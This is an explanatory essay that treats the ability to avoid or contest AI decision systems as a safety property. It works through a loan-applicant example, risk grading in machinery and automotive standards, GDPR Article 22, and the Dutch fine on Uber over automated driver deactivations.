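# Whether Affected People Can Avoid or Contest an AI System, Treated as a Safety Property

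## What does it mean to avoid or contest an AI system?

Employers, benefit agencies, lenders and many other organisations use AI systems to help make decisions about people. A typical system takes in data about a person and produces a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and the organisation then grants or refuses an interview, a payment or a loan. The person seldom has any say in which system is used, and may not know that one was involved.

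Avoidability and contestability can both protect a person affected by an AI system. Avoidability is how far they can keep the system from deciding about them without losing access to what they applied for. Contestability is how far they can challenge a decision already made and have it corrected. The distinction resembles the one the economist Albert Hirschman drew between exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (complaining to it). *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) summarises his view that each is often more effective when combined with the other, as in a boycott. The parallel is loose because Hirschman's dissatisfied member leaves the organisation, whereas someone who avoids a lender's scoring system usually still wants the loan.

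### How a score becomes a refusal

Lending shows the mechanism most clearly. A lender cannot observe in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it relies on features, which are recorded facts such as income, existing debt and years in a job. A model, which is a formula or program fitted to the records of past borrowers, turns these features into a score that represents the likelihood of repayment or default. The lender can then rank applicants from most to least creditworthy, as *A new approach to rating scale definition with quantum-inspired optimization* (2026) describes. It refuses everyone below a threshold.

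*Neighbourhood flood damage amplifies mortgage default cascades* (2026) simulates a mortgage lender that scores applicants with points. The lender admits those who score at least 200 out of 300, which 16.5% of applicants do. Among those admitted, 70% have a monthly income above 3,000 euros, compared with 28% of all applicants. Seniority also earns points, but 99.95% of applicants fall in the same seniority band, so it adds the same 13 points to almost every score.

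Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the rule as a formula. In simplified notation, the lender approves an applicant if p(x) > t, where x is the feature values the lender holds, p(x) is the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and t is the threshold. A refusal can be wrong because of any of the three. The values in x may be false because the applicant made a mistake on the form or the lender stored old data. The model's estimate may be poor. Even with true data and an excellent model, a threshold on a probability will exclude some people who would have repaid.

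Suppose Ruth Adler, a self-employed electrician, asks a lender for 9,000 euros to buy a van. From the data on file, the model estimates her chance of repaying at 0.87, and the lender approves only applicants above 0.90. If the estimate is sound, 87 of every 100 applicants with her score would repay, and the lender refuses all 100. This threshold is not necessarily careless, since a lender that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at exactly 0.90. Still, the 87 refusals are wrongful in the plain sense that those applicants would have repaid, which is what the lender cares about. The equivalent in hiring is rejecting someone who could have done the job, and in welfare it is refusing someone who was entitled to the payment.

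Lenders rarely find out about these mistakes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender, which cover 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications. The lender could count its mistaken approvals, because 8,644 of the loans ended in default, but not its mistaken refusals, because rejected applicants had no loan to repay. The usual accounting also leaves out the applicant's losses, such as Ruth's van and the jobs she cannot take without it. In the cost formula that *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) applies to credit scoring, a wrongful refusal costs only the profit the lender would have made on that customer, adjusted for what it can expect from lending the money to someone else.

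### Who is involved

Ruth is an affected person, which means that an AI system helps make a decision about her, whether or not she uses the system herself. The user in her case is the loan officer who reads the score off a screen. One person can have both roles, as when a customer applies through an app that scores her on the spot, so *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) counts both direct consumers of a technology and anyone else subject to its decisions as affected people.

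The developer is the organisation that builds the model or decision product, and the deployer is the one that uses it to make decisions about people. A bank that builds its own scorecard is both. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction in its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, but calls developers "providers". The same article mentions "affected persons" as a separate group with rights of their own, but does not define them.

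Confusing an AI system's users with the people it affects leads to safeguards that help the wrong party. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes tools that let expert users question a model and give it feedback from procedures that let people appeal decisions about them. An override button on a loan officer's screen helps an applicant only if she can reach the officer. The distinction also applies to refusal. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites research in which staff chose not to work with algorithmic tools they were supposed to use, and describes this as opting out. But the staff made that choice, and the people whose cases they handled may never have known about it.

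### One application, from notice to repair

Ruth's first chance to act comes before any decision. If the application form tells her that a model will score her, she has notice. An opt-out would let her ask the lender not to use the model in her case. Opting out helps her only if there is an alternative route, such as a credit officer who reads her accounts and can grant the same loan on the same terms. That route is no use to her if the officer needs six weeks and the seller of the van will wait only one.

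Suppose she does not opt out, and the lender refuses her. She now needs to know why. The lender tells her in a letter that existing debt counted against her, but she has no debt. She paid off her last loan two years ago, and the credit bureau (the company that supplies lenders with people's borrowing records) still lists it as open. She asks for the data to be corrected, but correcting it does not change the refusal until somebody decides the case again. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a statute on automated decisions, has the same gap. It requires deployers to tell people how to correct inaccurate personal data, but the duty does not extend to correcting predictions or scores.

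So Ruth appeals, asking the lender to look at the decision again and change it if it was wrong. She needs human review, which means reconsideration by a person with the information, time and authority to change the outcome. The Colorado bill has a usable description of such a reviewer, who must be able to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, have training for the task and not default to the system's output. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) reviews research on procedural justice indicating that people find an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it.

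The reviewer sees that the old loan is closed. With the right data the model gives 0.93, and Ruth gets her money five weeks late. Meanwhile she has spent 600 euros hiring a van, and reversing the decision does not by itself repay her. If the lender will not pay, she has to look elsewhere. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) divides the channels for contesting a decision into the courts and non-judicial ones such as mediation or an ombudsperson, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover 600 euros.

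| Point | Who controls it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Lender | The notice sits in terms that nobody opens |
| Opt-out | Lender, unless a law requires one | Refusing the model ends the application |
| Alternative route | Lender, through staffing and budget | The officer can only approve smaller loans |
| Reasons | Lender, with information from the developer | The letter lists factors that made no difference |
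| Correction of data | Credit bureau and lender | The record changes and the decision does not |
| Appeal | Ruth starts it; the lender sets the form and deadline | The deadline passes before the reasons arrive |
| Human review | Lender, with documentation from the developer | The reviewer repeats the score |
| Repair of the loss | Lender, or an outside body that can order it | The claim costs more than the loss |

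Ruth controls very little of this beyond whether to ask. The lender controls most of it and may be embarrassed by an appeal. The developer never meets her, but the lender cannot explain or review a score if the developer did not provide any account of the product's inputs and limits. The Colorado bill therefore requires developers to give deployers this documentation, including instructions for human review where applicable.

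### Avoiding, contesting and trying again

Avoidability consists of the opt-out and the alternative route, while contestability covers reasons, correction, appeal, review and repair. Notice supports both. A system can be avoidable without being contestable, or the reverse. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Colorado gives people human review of adverse outcomes but no opt-out, while California requires businesses to offer an opt-out unless they provide an appeal to a human reviewer.

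California's rule treats an appeal as an acceptable substitute for an opt-out, but the two put Ruth in different positions. She has to decide whether to opt out before she knows whether the score will hurt her, so she may give up a quick approval for nothing. When she appeals, she knows exactly what went wrong for her, but the loss has already begun. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* discusses a third arrangement, in which a system passes its least certain cases to a person, and designers try to keep the number of such cases down because human effort is limited. The deployer decides which cases leave the automated route, so this arrangement doesn't let the affected person choose to avoid the system. Her case will stay automated if the system is wrong about her but has high confidence.

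Recourse, by contrast, means the steps a person can take to get a better decision next time, assuming the first one was correct. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her to the interview. This is good advice if the rejection was sound. But if Ruth's lender had told her to come back with a higher income, she might have spent a year working around the credit bureau's mistake.

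Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contestability, which aims at a past one. A person seeking recourse needs to know about features she can change, whereas grounds for contesting a decision often lie in features she cannot easily change, such as race or age, which the decision-maker should not have used. A single explanation will therefore rarely serve both purposes, and a lender that only tells applicants how to improve gives them little basis for an appeal.

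### Narrow and broad contestability

Writers disagree about how broadly to define "contestability." Huang and Grote define it narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision about her be revoked. They require only evidence strong enough to trigger a review, not evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. They prefer the narrow definition because, in practice, what an institution must show to justify using a model on a whole population differs from what a refused applicant needs to know about her own case.

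In the broad sense, contestability is an ongoing relation between people and those who run the system, and it can cover both the system's design and its later use. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) allows challenges to a single output, to how the model arrived at it, or to the model as a whole. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 real disputes and found that they tended to be long and repetitive, with each institutional response provoking new challenges. Some ended in restitution for individuals and others in changes to a system or a policy, and success was often partial or reversible. They selected well-documented, high-impact cases, so their findings are weak evidence about ordinary appeals that go unreported. The cases do show that procedures for individual appeals leave out collective campaigns, such as the one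 by British students that got an entire A-level grading algorithm withdrawn.

The narrow sense seems to be more common outside the research literature. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) examined the submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found that most described contestability as an appeal after the decision. The narrow sense is also easier to measure, using uptake (the share of people offered an opt-out or an appeal who use it) and the reversal rate (the share of appeals that change the decision). But if the credit bureau has mishandled 2,000 closed loans, Ruth's successful appeal corrects one file, and correcting the other 1,999 requires contestability in the broad sense.

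### Risk, safety properties and meaningful refusal

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For Ruth, the probability is the chance that the lender wrongly refuses her and nobody corrects the mistake in time, and the severity is what she loses. A safety property is a feature of a system in its setting that lowers this risk. The definition includes the setting because two lenders can buy identical software and still expose their applicants to different risks if one has a staffed appeals desk and the other has an unread mailbox.

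A formal right to refuse or appeal is therefore weak evidence of safety. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, warns of appeals that are merely theatrical, and proposes a practical test: whether an affected person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial second look, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. His test concerns contesting. Avoiding a system needs a test of its own, because an opt-out can fail without anyone ever rejecting a request. Refusal is meaningful when all four of these conditions hold:

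1. The person knows, before the decision, that the system will be used and how to refuse it.
2. She can afford to refuse, counting time and effort as well as money.
3. Nobody penalises her for refusing, whether openly or by treating the refusal as a bad sign.
4. Refusal leads to a comparable decision by another route: the same loan, job or payment is available, on similar terms, soon enough to be of use.

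## Does being avoidable make a system safer?

When safety engineers assess a machine or a car, they already consider people's chances of getting out of the way. The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea for decisions about people, and philosophers and social scientists have given other reasons to care whether people can opt out of a system or appeal its decisions. Some of these arguments imply that an avoidable system does less harm, while others imply only that people have less reason to object to it.

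### Avoidance in machinery standards

ISO 13849-1 is an international standard for the parts of a machine's control system that protect people, such as the circuit that stops a press when someone opens its guard door. Before designing the circuit, an engineer follows a branching diagram called a risk graph to determine how reliable it must be, from performance level a, the least demanding, to level e. As the German occupational safety institute IFA (2017) explains, the branches depend on how severe the injury would be, how often or how long people face the hazard, and whether they could avoid it or limit the harm.

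The operator of a metal press may have to reach between the dies in every cycle. A crushed hand is a serious injury, and the exposure is frequent. If the dies close slowly and the operator has room to pull back, avoidance is "possible under specific conditions" and the graph leads to level d. If the dies close too fast for that, avoidance is "scarcely possible" and the graph leads to level e. A level-d function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average, and a level-e function less than once in ten million.

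| Injury and exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent exposure | b | c |
| Serious injury, rare exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent exposure | d | e |

In every row, making the hazard avoidable lowers the required level by one step, while making the injury slight instead of serious lowers it by two. At the same exposure, a serious hazard that people can avoid therefore still requires more reliability than a slight one they cannot avoid.

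A related standard, IEC 62061, uses points instead of branches. Leuze's *Risk Assessment*, a white paper from a sensor manufacturer, gives the avoidance scores as 1 if avoidance is probable, 3 if it is rarely possible and 5 if it is impossible. The engineer adds points for exposure and for the likelihood of a hazardous event, then uses the total and the severity of the injury to look up a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 3. Suppose a machine could sever a finger, people approach it every hour (5 points) and the hazardous event is probable (4 points). If people can probably avoid the injury, the total is 10 and the machine needs SIL 1. If they cannot, the total is 14 and it needs SIL 3. But where someone could die, every total up to 10 leads to SIL 2, so a rare and unlikely hazard gets the same rating whether or not people could avoid it.

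When engineers judge whether a hazard is avoidable under ISO 13849-1, they may consider only what is physically possible, according to IFA. They must ignore any protection that comes from the control system, because the control system could fail. In IFA's example, rollers cannot trap a hand in normal operation, but a fault could reverse them and draw the hand in, so the engineer cannot count the normal direction of rotation as protection. An opt-out has the same weakness if the scoring system administers it. Suppose Ruth Adler, the electrician who wants a van loan, ticks a box for a human decision, and the lender's scoring software also sorts the applications. A fault could send hers back to the model without anyone noticing.

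The 2023 edition of the standard gives engineers more help with this judgement. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists five factors, three of which can each rule out avoidance alone: the hazard arises too quickly, people have no physical way to escape it, or they cannot perceive it. The other two, the user's skill and the complexity of the work, count only in combination. Pilz's *EN ISO 13849-1*, a manufacturer's guide, adds that escape and perception get the best rating only if each is possible in at least half of cases.

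Under these rules, an applicant who does not know that a model will score her cannot avoid the hazard, however good the alternative route is. Knowing about the model corresponds to the first condition of meaningful refusal, and having room to escape corresponds roughly to the fourth, a comparable decision by another route. The machinery standard has no equivalent of the conditions about cost and penalties. An operator loses nothing by stepping back from a press, but Ruth may lose the van if she refuses.

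### When nobody can intervene

ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, uses the term "controllability." FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, defines it as the ability to avoid harm through the timely reactions of the people involved. These can include passengers and people near the vehicle as well as the driver, so the concept can cover affected people who did not choose the car, such as pedestrians.

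Engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability, and the combination determines an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, the strictest, or no special requirement. For the worst injuries in the most common driving situations, the level is D if fewer than 90% of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, C if at least 90% could, and B if at least 99% could. These thresholds are far above the share of people who would use a typical opt-out, and an escape that works for one person in twenty would not lower the level. The comparison is imperfect, because almost everyone tries to avoid a crash, while many people who could refuse a scoring model do not want to.

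The ratings also involve a good deal of judgement. Chomicz, Müller-Lerwe and colleagues collected 410 different justifications for controllability ratings from 16 risk assessments in *Controlled Natural Languages for Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2018). One of their examples reads in full, "Difficult to control for an average driver."

This method has a gap when no human can intervene, as in a driverless car. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (Shah and Ibarra, 2025), a paper for the engineering society SAE, describes two options for engineers. They can assume the worst case, in which the event is uncontrollable, or depart from the standard by classifying the risk another way. The first option imposes stricter requirements even on parts that contribute nothing to the automation and fail in the same ways as before. In the example above, a part that needed level B with a driver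 would need level D without one. Shah and Ibarra consider this unnecessarily costly and suggest changing the definition of controllability, as long as the change introduces no new risks.

Their complaint is about the size of the penalty, but the same reasoning applies to decisions about people. A lender that closes a decent alternative to its scoring system makes that system riskier, even if the system itself doesn't change.

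*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) proposes rating the car's fallback instead of the driver's reactions. The scale runs from T0, a seamless transfer to a backup system, to T3, no workable fallback. The rating claimed for the design is then compared with the rating that the evidence supports in a particular scene. A car that can reliably pull over might rate T1 by design, but if the shoulder is blocked and the car can only stop in its lane, the evidence may support only T2. The manufacturer would then have to qualify its claim, test further or restrict where the car drives. A gap of two classes or more would invalidate the claim for that scene.

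Alternative routes for loan applicants need the same comparison. If a credit officer takes two days to decide a case in March but six weeks in December, applicants have a real alternative only in March, regardless of the lender's written policy.

### Avoidability in the AI Act

The AI Act imposes special duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, and the AI Act's *Article 7* governs how the European Commission may change that list. It takes effect for these uses on 2 December 2027. The Commission can add a use only if it falls in an area that the list already covers and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already there. In judging the risk, it has to consider several criteria, including these:

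- **Point (g):** how far people depend on the outcome, in particular because "for practical or legal reasons" they cannot reasonably opt out of it.
- **Point (h):** how far there is an imbalance of power, or people are vulnerable in relation to the deployer, for instance because of their age, knowledge or economic circumstances.
- **Point (i):** how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome.

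The word "practical" in point (g) means that a formal opt-out is not enough to show that someone can avoid the outcome. If refusing the model ends Ruth's application, she still depends on the outcome. Under an exception in point (i), harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse, so a company cannot argue that a discriminatory hiring tool poses little risk because rejected candidates can appeal. Point (k) takes account of existing EU measures for redress but excludes claims for damages, so Ruth's chance of suing for the 600 euros she spent on van hire would not count.

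The same criteria apply when the Commission removes a use from the list. In principle, it could remove a use partly because people had gained a practical way to refuse it, provided the removal did not lower the overall level of protection. Unlike the risk graph, the Act assigns no weights to the criteria and applies them to a whole category of use, such as credit scoring, so a lender with an excellent opt-out gets no reduction in its own duties under Article 7.

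### Voluntary risk, exit and domination

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of various activities. He concluded that the public accepts risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, about a thousand times greater than those it accepts from involuntary sources, such as electricity supply. He argued that this is because people can weigh the risks they choose by their own values, while someone else weighs the risks imposed on them.

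Critics disputed both Starr's number and his method. Otway and Cohen reanalysed his data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on his assumptions. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people directly which risks they found acceptable. Participants tolerated more risk from voluntary activities, but also from familiar and controllable ones. Because these characteristics tend to go together, it is hard to say how much of the tolerance is due to choice. People also do not always approve of the risks they live with, especially if they have never had an alternative.

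Even if Starr's figure were right, it would only measure how much risk people accept. Choosing to ski does not make a skier less likely to break a leg. Starr's argument gives a reason to hold unavoidable systems to a stricter standard, but it does not show that an opt-out prevents any wrongful refusals.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is more useful here because it describes how leaving could reduce errors. When a firm's product gets worse, some customers leave, the firm loses revenue, and its managers learn that something is wrong. Hirschman thought this worked best with a mixture of alert customers, who leave early enough to warn the firm, and inert ones, who stay and give it time to recover.

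An opt-out could give a lender a similar warning and reveal some mistaken refusals that it would otherwise never discover. If a credit officer approves people whom the model would have rejected, the lender can see how many of them repay. To identify these people, it could run the model on applicants' data afterwards, with their permission. This would help everyone still subject to the model, but only if the lender collects the figures and acts on them.

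The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason that does not depend on errors. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person dominates another if she has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if she never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Pettit's remedy is contestability, which requires grounds for challenging a decision, a channel for the challenge, and a forum that will hear it properly. On this view, a lender that need not answer to applicants has power over Ruth that a more accurate model would not remove. Point (h) of the AI Act reflects a similar worry about imbalances of power. But domination is a different kind of harm from a wrongful refusal, and Pettit's argument will not change the result of a risk assessment that counts only probability and loss.

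### Who leaves and who stays

An opt-out does not directly help people who do not use it. If 5% of applicants leave, the model still decides about the other 95% and makes errors about them as often as before. Similarly, under the machinery standards, a press with slow dies still needs a level-d safety function. Ruth's lender could reasonably say that a good alternative route protects those who take it, but the lender would still owe everyone else an accurate model.

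The people who leave are also unlikely to be a random sample. Hirschman noticed that the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and that they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. His best-known example is schooling, where the parents most troubled by a decline in public schools may be the first to pay for private ones. Refusing a scoring model takes time, confidence and sometimes the ability to wait for a slower decision. Suppose 9% of the better-off half of applicants opt out, and 1% of the poorer half. Overall, 5% of applicants opt out, but nine in ten of them are from the better-off half. Abolishing the opt-out would not help the poorer applicants, but making the alternative route free and quick might.

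A third worry is that the option to leave shifts responsibility onto the person at risk, so that a lender can tell a wrongly refused applicant that she should have opted out. Machine safety has a rule against this. According to Leuze, ISO 12100, the field's general standard, requires manufacturers to change the design first, then add technical protection, then give warnings, and only then leave people to protect themselves. So telling workers about a hazard does not excuse a manufacturer from installing a guard. IFA likewise accepts user information as a way to reduce risk only in exceptional cases.

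The objection is still partly right, because the risk graph does permit a less reliable safety function when the operator can step back. But a press operator usually has some training and can see the dies. A loan applicant has neither advantage, so there is less reason to relax the requirements on the lender's model.

### Leaving one system for another like it

Exit in Hirschman's sense requires somewhere better to go. If many deployers use the same model, a person it misjudges will meet the same mistake at each of them. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 12% of applicants. If their errors were independent, about 0.17% of people would get a wrong refusal from all three. If all three use the same model with the same data and threshold, the figure is 12%. Real lenders fall in between, because even different models learn from similar records.

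Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that firms can make worse hires overall if they all adopt one algorithm, even when it is more accurate than the method each would otherwise use. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial systems for tasks such as recognising spoken commands, and found that every available model failed on the same input more often than independent errors would explain. These were not loan or job decisions, so the result shows only that competing products can make the same errors.

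Monoculture is a strong objection to counting the freedom to go elsewhere as avoidability, but a weaker one to counting an alternative route within the same organisation, where a person reads the file and may notice what the model missed. That person still needs different evidence from what the model used. Ruth's trouble came from a credit bureau that still listed a closed loan. A credit officer who relied on the bureau's file would make the same mistake as the model, but one who asked for her bank statements probably would not.

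### When the human alternative is worse

A more basic objection is that machine-learning tools often make fewer errors overall than people on tasks both can perform, as the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which replacing judges' decisions with a predictive tool could have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. He also describes how, in 2018, community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to abandon an effective tool for locating defective water pipes and return to human judgement. The city then found far fewer of them.

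Huq also doubts that individual rights would do much to correct imbalances of power. He says it takes "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals, each open to pressure from a state or company, to do so by using a right one at a time. He points to privacy law, where consent has protected people poorly, partly because they accept small immediate rewards in return for lasting losses. He would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision," from a tool that does not rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual performance standards. He accepts that machines are unsuitable where data are lacking or the decision has an ethical component.

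Huq considers whether a general right is justified in state decisions, so an opt-out could still help in particular settings, as one of his own examples shows. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into the result. A tool can be better than people on average and still make mistakes that a person would catch easily. It can also receive a false record about Ruth even if it meets Huq's standard. But he is right that human judgement is not automatically safer, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters.

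Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender. The model wrongly refuses 12% of applicants, credit officers wrongly refuse 8%, and 5% of applicants opt out of the model when allowed to. Without an opt-out, there are 1,200 wrongful refusals. With one, the model wrongly refuses 1,140 of the 9,500 people who stay, and the officers wrongly refuse 40 of the 500 who leave. The total is 1,180, so the opt-out prevents 20 of the 1,200 wrongful refusals, or 1.7%.

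If the two error rates were swapped, the model alone would wrongly refuse 800 people. With the opt-out, the model would wrongly refuse 760 and the officers 60, for a total of 820. The same opt-out, with the same uptake, would therefore add 20 wrongful refusals.

In general, an opt-out prevents N × u × (m − h) wrongful refusals, where N is the number of applicants, u is uptake, m is the model's rate of wrongful refusal and h is the human rate, both measured on the people who opt out. If h is greater than m, the opt-out causes more wrongful refusals than it prevents. In the first example, even officers who never made a mistake would prevent only 60 of the 1,200 wrongful refusals, because only 500 people reach them. If the lender checks its model less carefully because it relies on the opt-out as a safeguard, a rise in the model's error rate from 12% to about 12.2% among those who stay would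 cancel the opt-out's gain.

The calculation so far assumes that the people who opt out are typical, but they may not be. Suppose the 500 have unusual records, such as irregular income from self-employment, and the model wrongly refuses 30% of them, while officers wrongly refuse 8%. Opting out then prevents 110 wrongful refusals instead of 20. Opting out can also help when officers make more errors than the model on average. If the model wrongly refuses 8% of all applicants but 20% of those who opt out, and officers wrongly refuse 12% of the same group, opting out prevents 40 wrongful refusals. If officers also find these records difficult and wrongly refuse 25%, opting out adds 25 wrongful refusals.

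Comparing only the wrongful refusals can also mislead, because officers might have a lower rate just from approving more people, including more who will default. That may be good for applicants like Ruth, but it does not show that the officers judge better, and a lender that loses money on the alternative route will be tempted to close it.

Opting out also helps less when applicants do not know what the system might get wrong about them. Ruth might sensibly prefer an officer who can read her accounts, because she knows her income is irregular. But she does not know that the bureau still lists her old loan, so the mistake that will lose her the van gives her no reason to opt out.

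## What do current laws let people refuse or challenge?

A law that forbids the lender to decide by machine alone can protect Ruth even if she sees no reason to opt out. Other laws let people refuse the system if they ask in time, or contest the decision afterwards, and some entitle them only to an explanation. European data protection law has elements of each, and lawyers have long disagreed about how its main rule works.

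### The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) sets out three conditions for this right: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

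The word "solely" excludes many decisions from Article 22. If Ruth's loan officer weighs the score against her accounts and can depart from it, the article does not apply, so it gives her no way to avoid the model. If the officer merely passes the score on, the article does apply, because the EU's data protection authorities disregard token reviews.

Three exceptions allow a lender to leave the decision to a machine: when this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, when EU or national law authorises it, and when the applicant explicitly consents. Only the consent exception works like an opt-out. Under the GDPR, people must be free to withhold consent, so a lender that relied on Ruth's consent would need another way to decide her case if she said no.

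A lender that relies on the contract exception can score a loan applicant without asking her. She has no right to avoid the automated decision, but the lender must let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The same safeguards apply when someone consents, while a law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

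The phrase "right not to be subject" in Article 22 leaves open whether people have to invoke the right. If they do, a lender can automate its refusals until somebody objects. If the article is a prohibition, the lender needs one of the three exceptions before it scores anyone. The data protection authorities read it as a prohibition in their 2017 guidelines, and so did the EU's Court of Justice in its 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

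Reading the law as a ban can have very different effects from reading it as an opt-out. In the earlier example of 10,000 loan applicants, where the model made more errors than the credit officers, an opt-out prevented 20 wrongful refusals. A ban would prevent 400 by sending every case to an officer. But if the two error rates were swapped, a ban would add 400 wrongful refusals, so Huq's worry about human error applies more strongly to a ban than to an opt-out.

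### Uber and its drivers

The largest fine under Article 22 concerns Uber drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how they drove and how customers rated them, and it could deactivate their accounts, which would stop them from earning through Uber.

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, brought a collective complaint to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint also covered the information drivers received and the transfer of their data outside the EU. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It fined Uber 10 million euros in 2023 over the information and 290 million euros in 2024 over the transfers.

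The AP's third decision on the complaint, announced on 21 August 2026, dealt with the deactivations. The AP found that Uber, with no human involvement, had suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud and had suspended or permanently removed others for low ratings. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. It fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a report on a marketing news site, puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

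Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. The Reuters journalist Toby Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports its defence:

- Its policies include human reviews and give drivers opportunities to dispute a suspension.
- Suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare, were usually brief.
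- It never automated permanent deactivations, although the AP found that it sometimes did.
- Few drivers were affected. In 2021 it deactivated 126 in Europe because of low ratings.

The figure of 126 covers only one of the five years and excludes everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud. But the AP has not published its own count, and we can't infer from the size of the fine how many drivers lost income or how many of those had done nothing wrong. Uber's first point, even if true, is only a partial answer. Being able to dispute a suspension gives drivers some contestability, but the AP's complaint was that nobody reviewed their cases before their income stopped.

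The AP's findings also show that the dispute over Article 22 can matter less in practice than in theory. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of EU data protection authorities, describes Uber as having breached a prohibition. The decision itself, as quoted in Stanciuc's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026), refers to the drivers' right not to be subject to automated decisions. Under either wording, the AP faulted Uber for leaving humans out of the process, rather than for ignoring drivers who had asked for a human to be involved.

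Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final ruling. Uber is also still fighting the two earlier fines. Such appeals often have a chance, since PPC Land cites an analysis in which nearly 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines had been annulled or was being challenged. Even if the fine stands, it will not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, is preparing a class action for compensation, six years after the original complaint.

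Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, including a self-employed driver's. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. Few other laws on automated decisions require this kind of remedy.

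EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company such as Uber and has to rely on Article 22 instead.

### Rewriting Article 22

Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), a paper from the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the package would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The package would also loosen the contract exception, so that automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

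PPC Land argues that under this text, Uber could have claimed that its contracts with drivers made automated suspensions necessary, even though its staff were able to check them first. Uber would still have owed drivers information, human intervention on request and a way to contest the decision. The case might then have depended on how well Uber's dispute process worked.

National governments have resisted part of the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed a first compromise draft that dropped the weakening of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised compromise from May, restores the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. However, its explanatory notes appear to keep the Commission's looser reading of the contract exception, the part that would matter most to Ruth. Under that reading, a lender could automate its refusals and offer human review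 only to applicants who complained.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In June, a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree.

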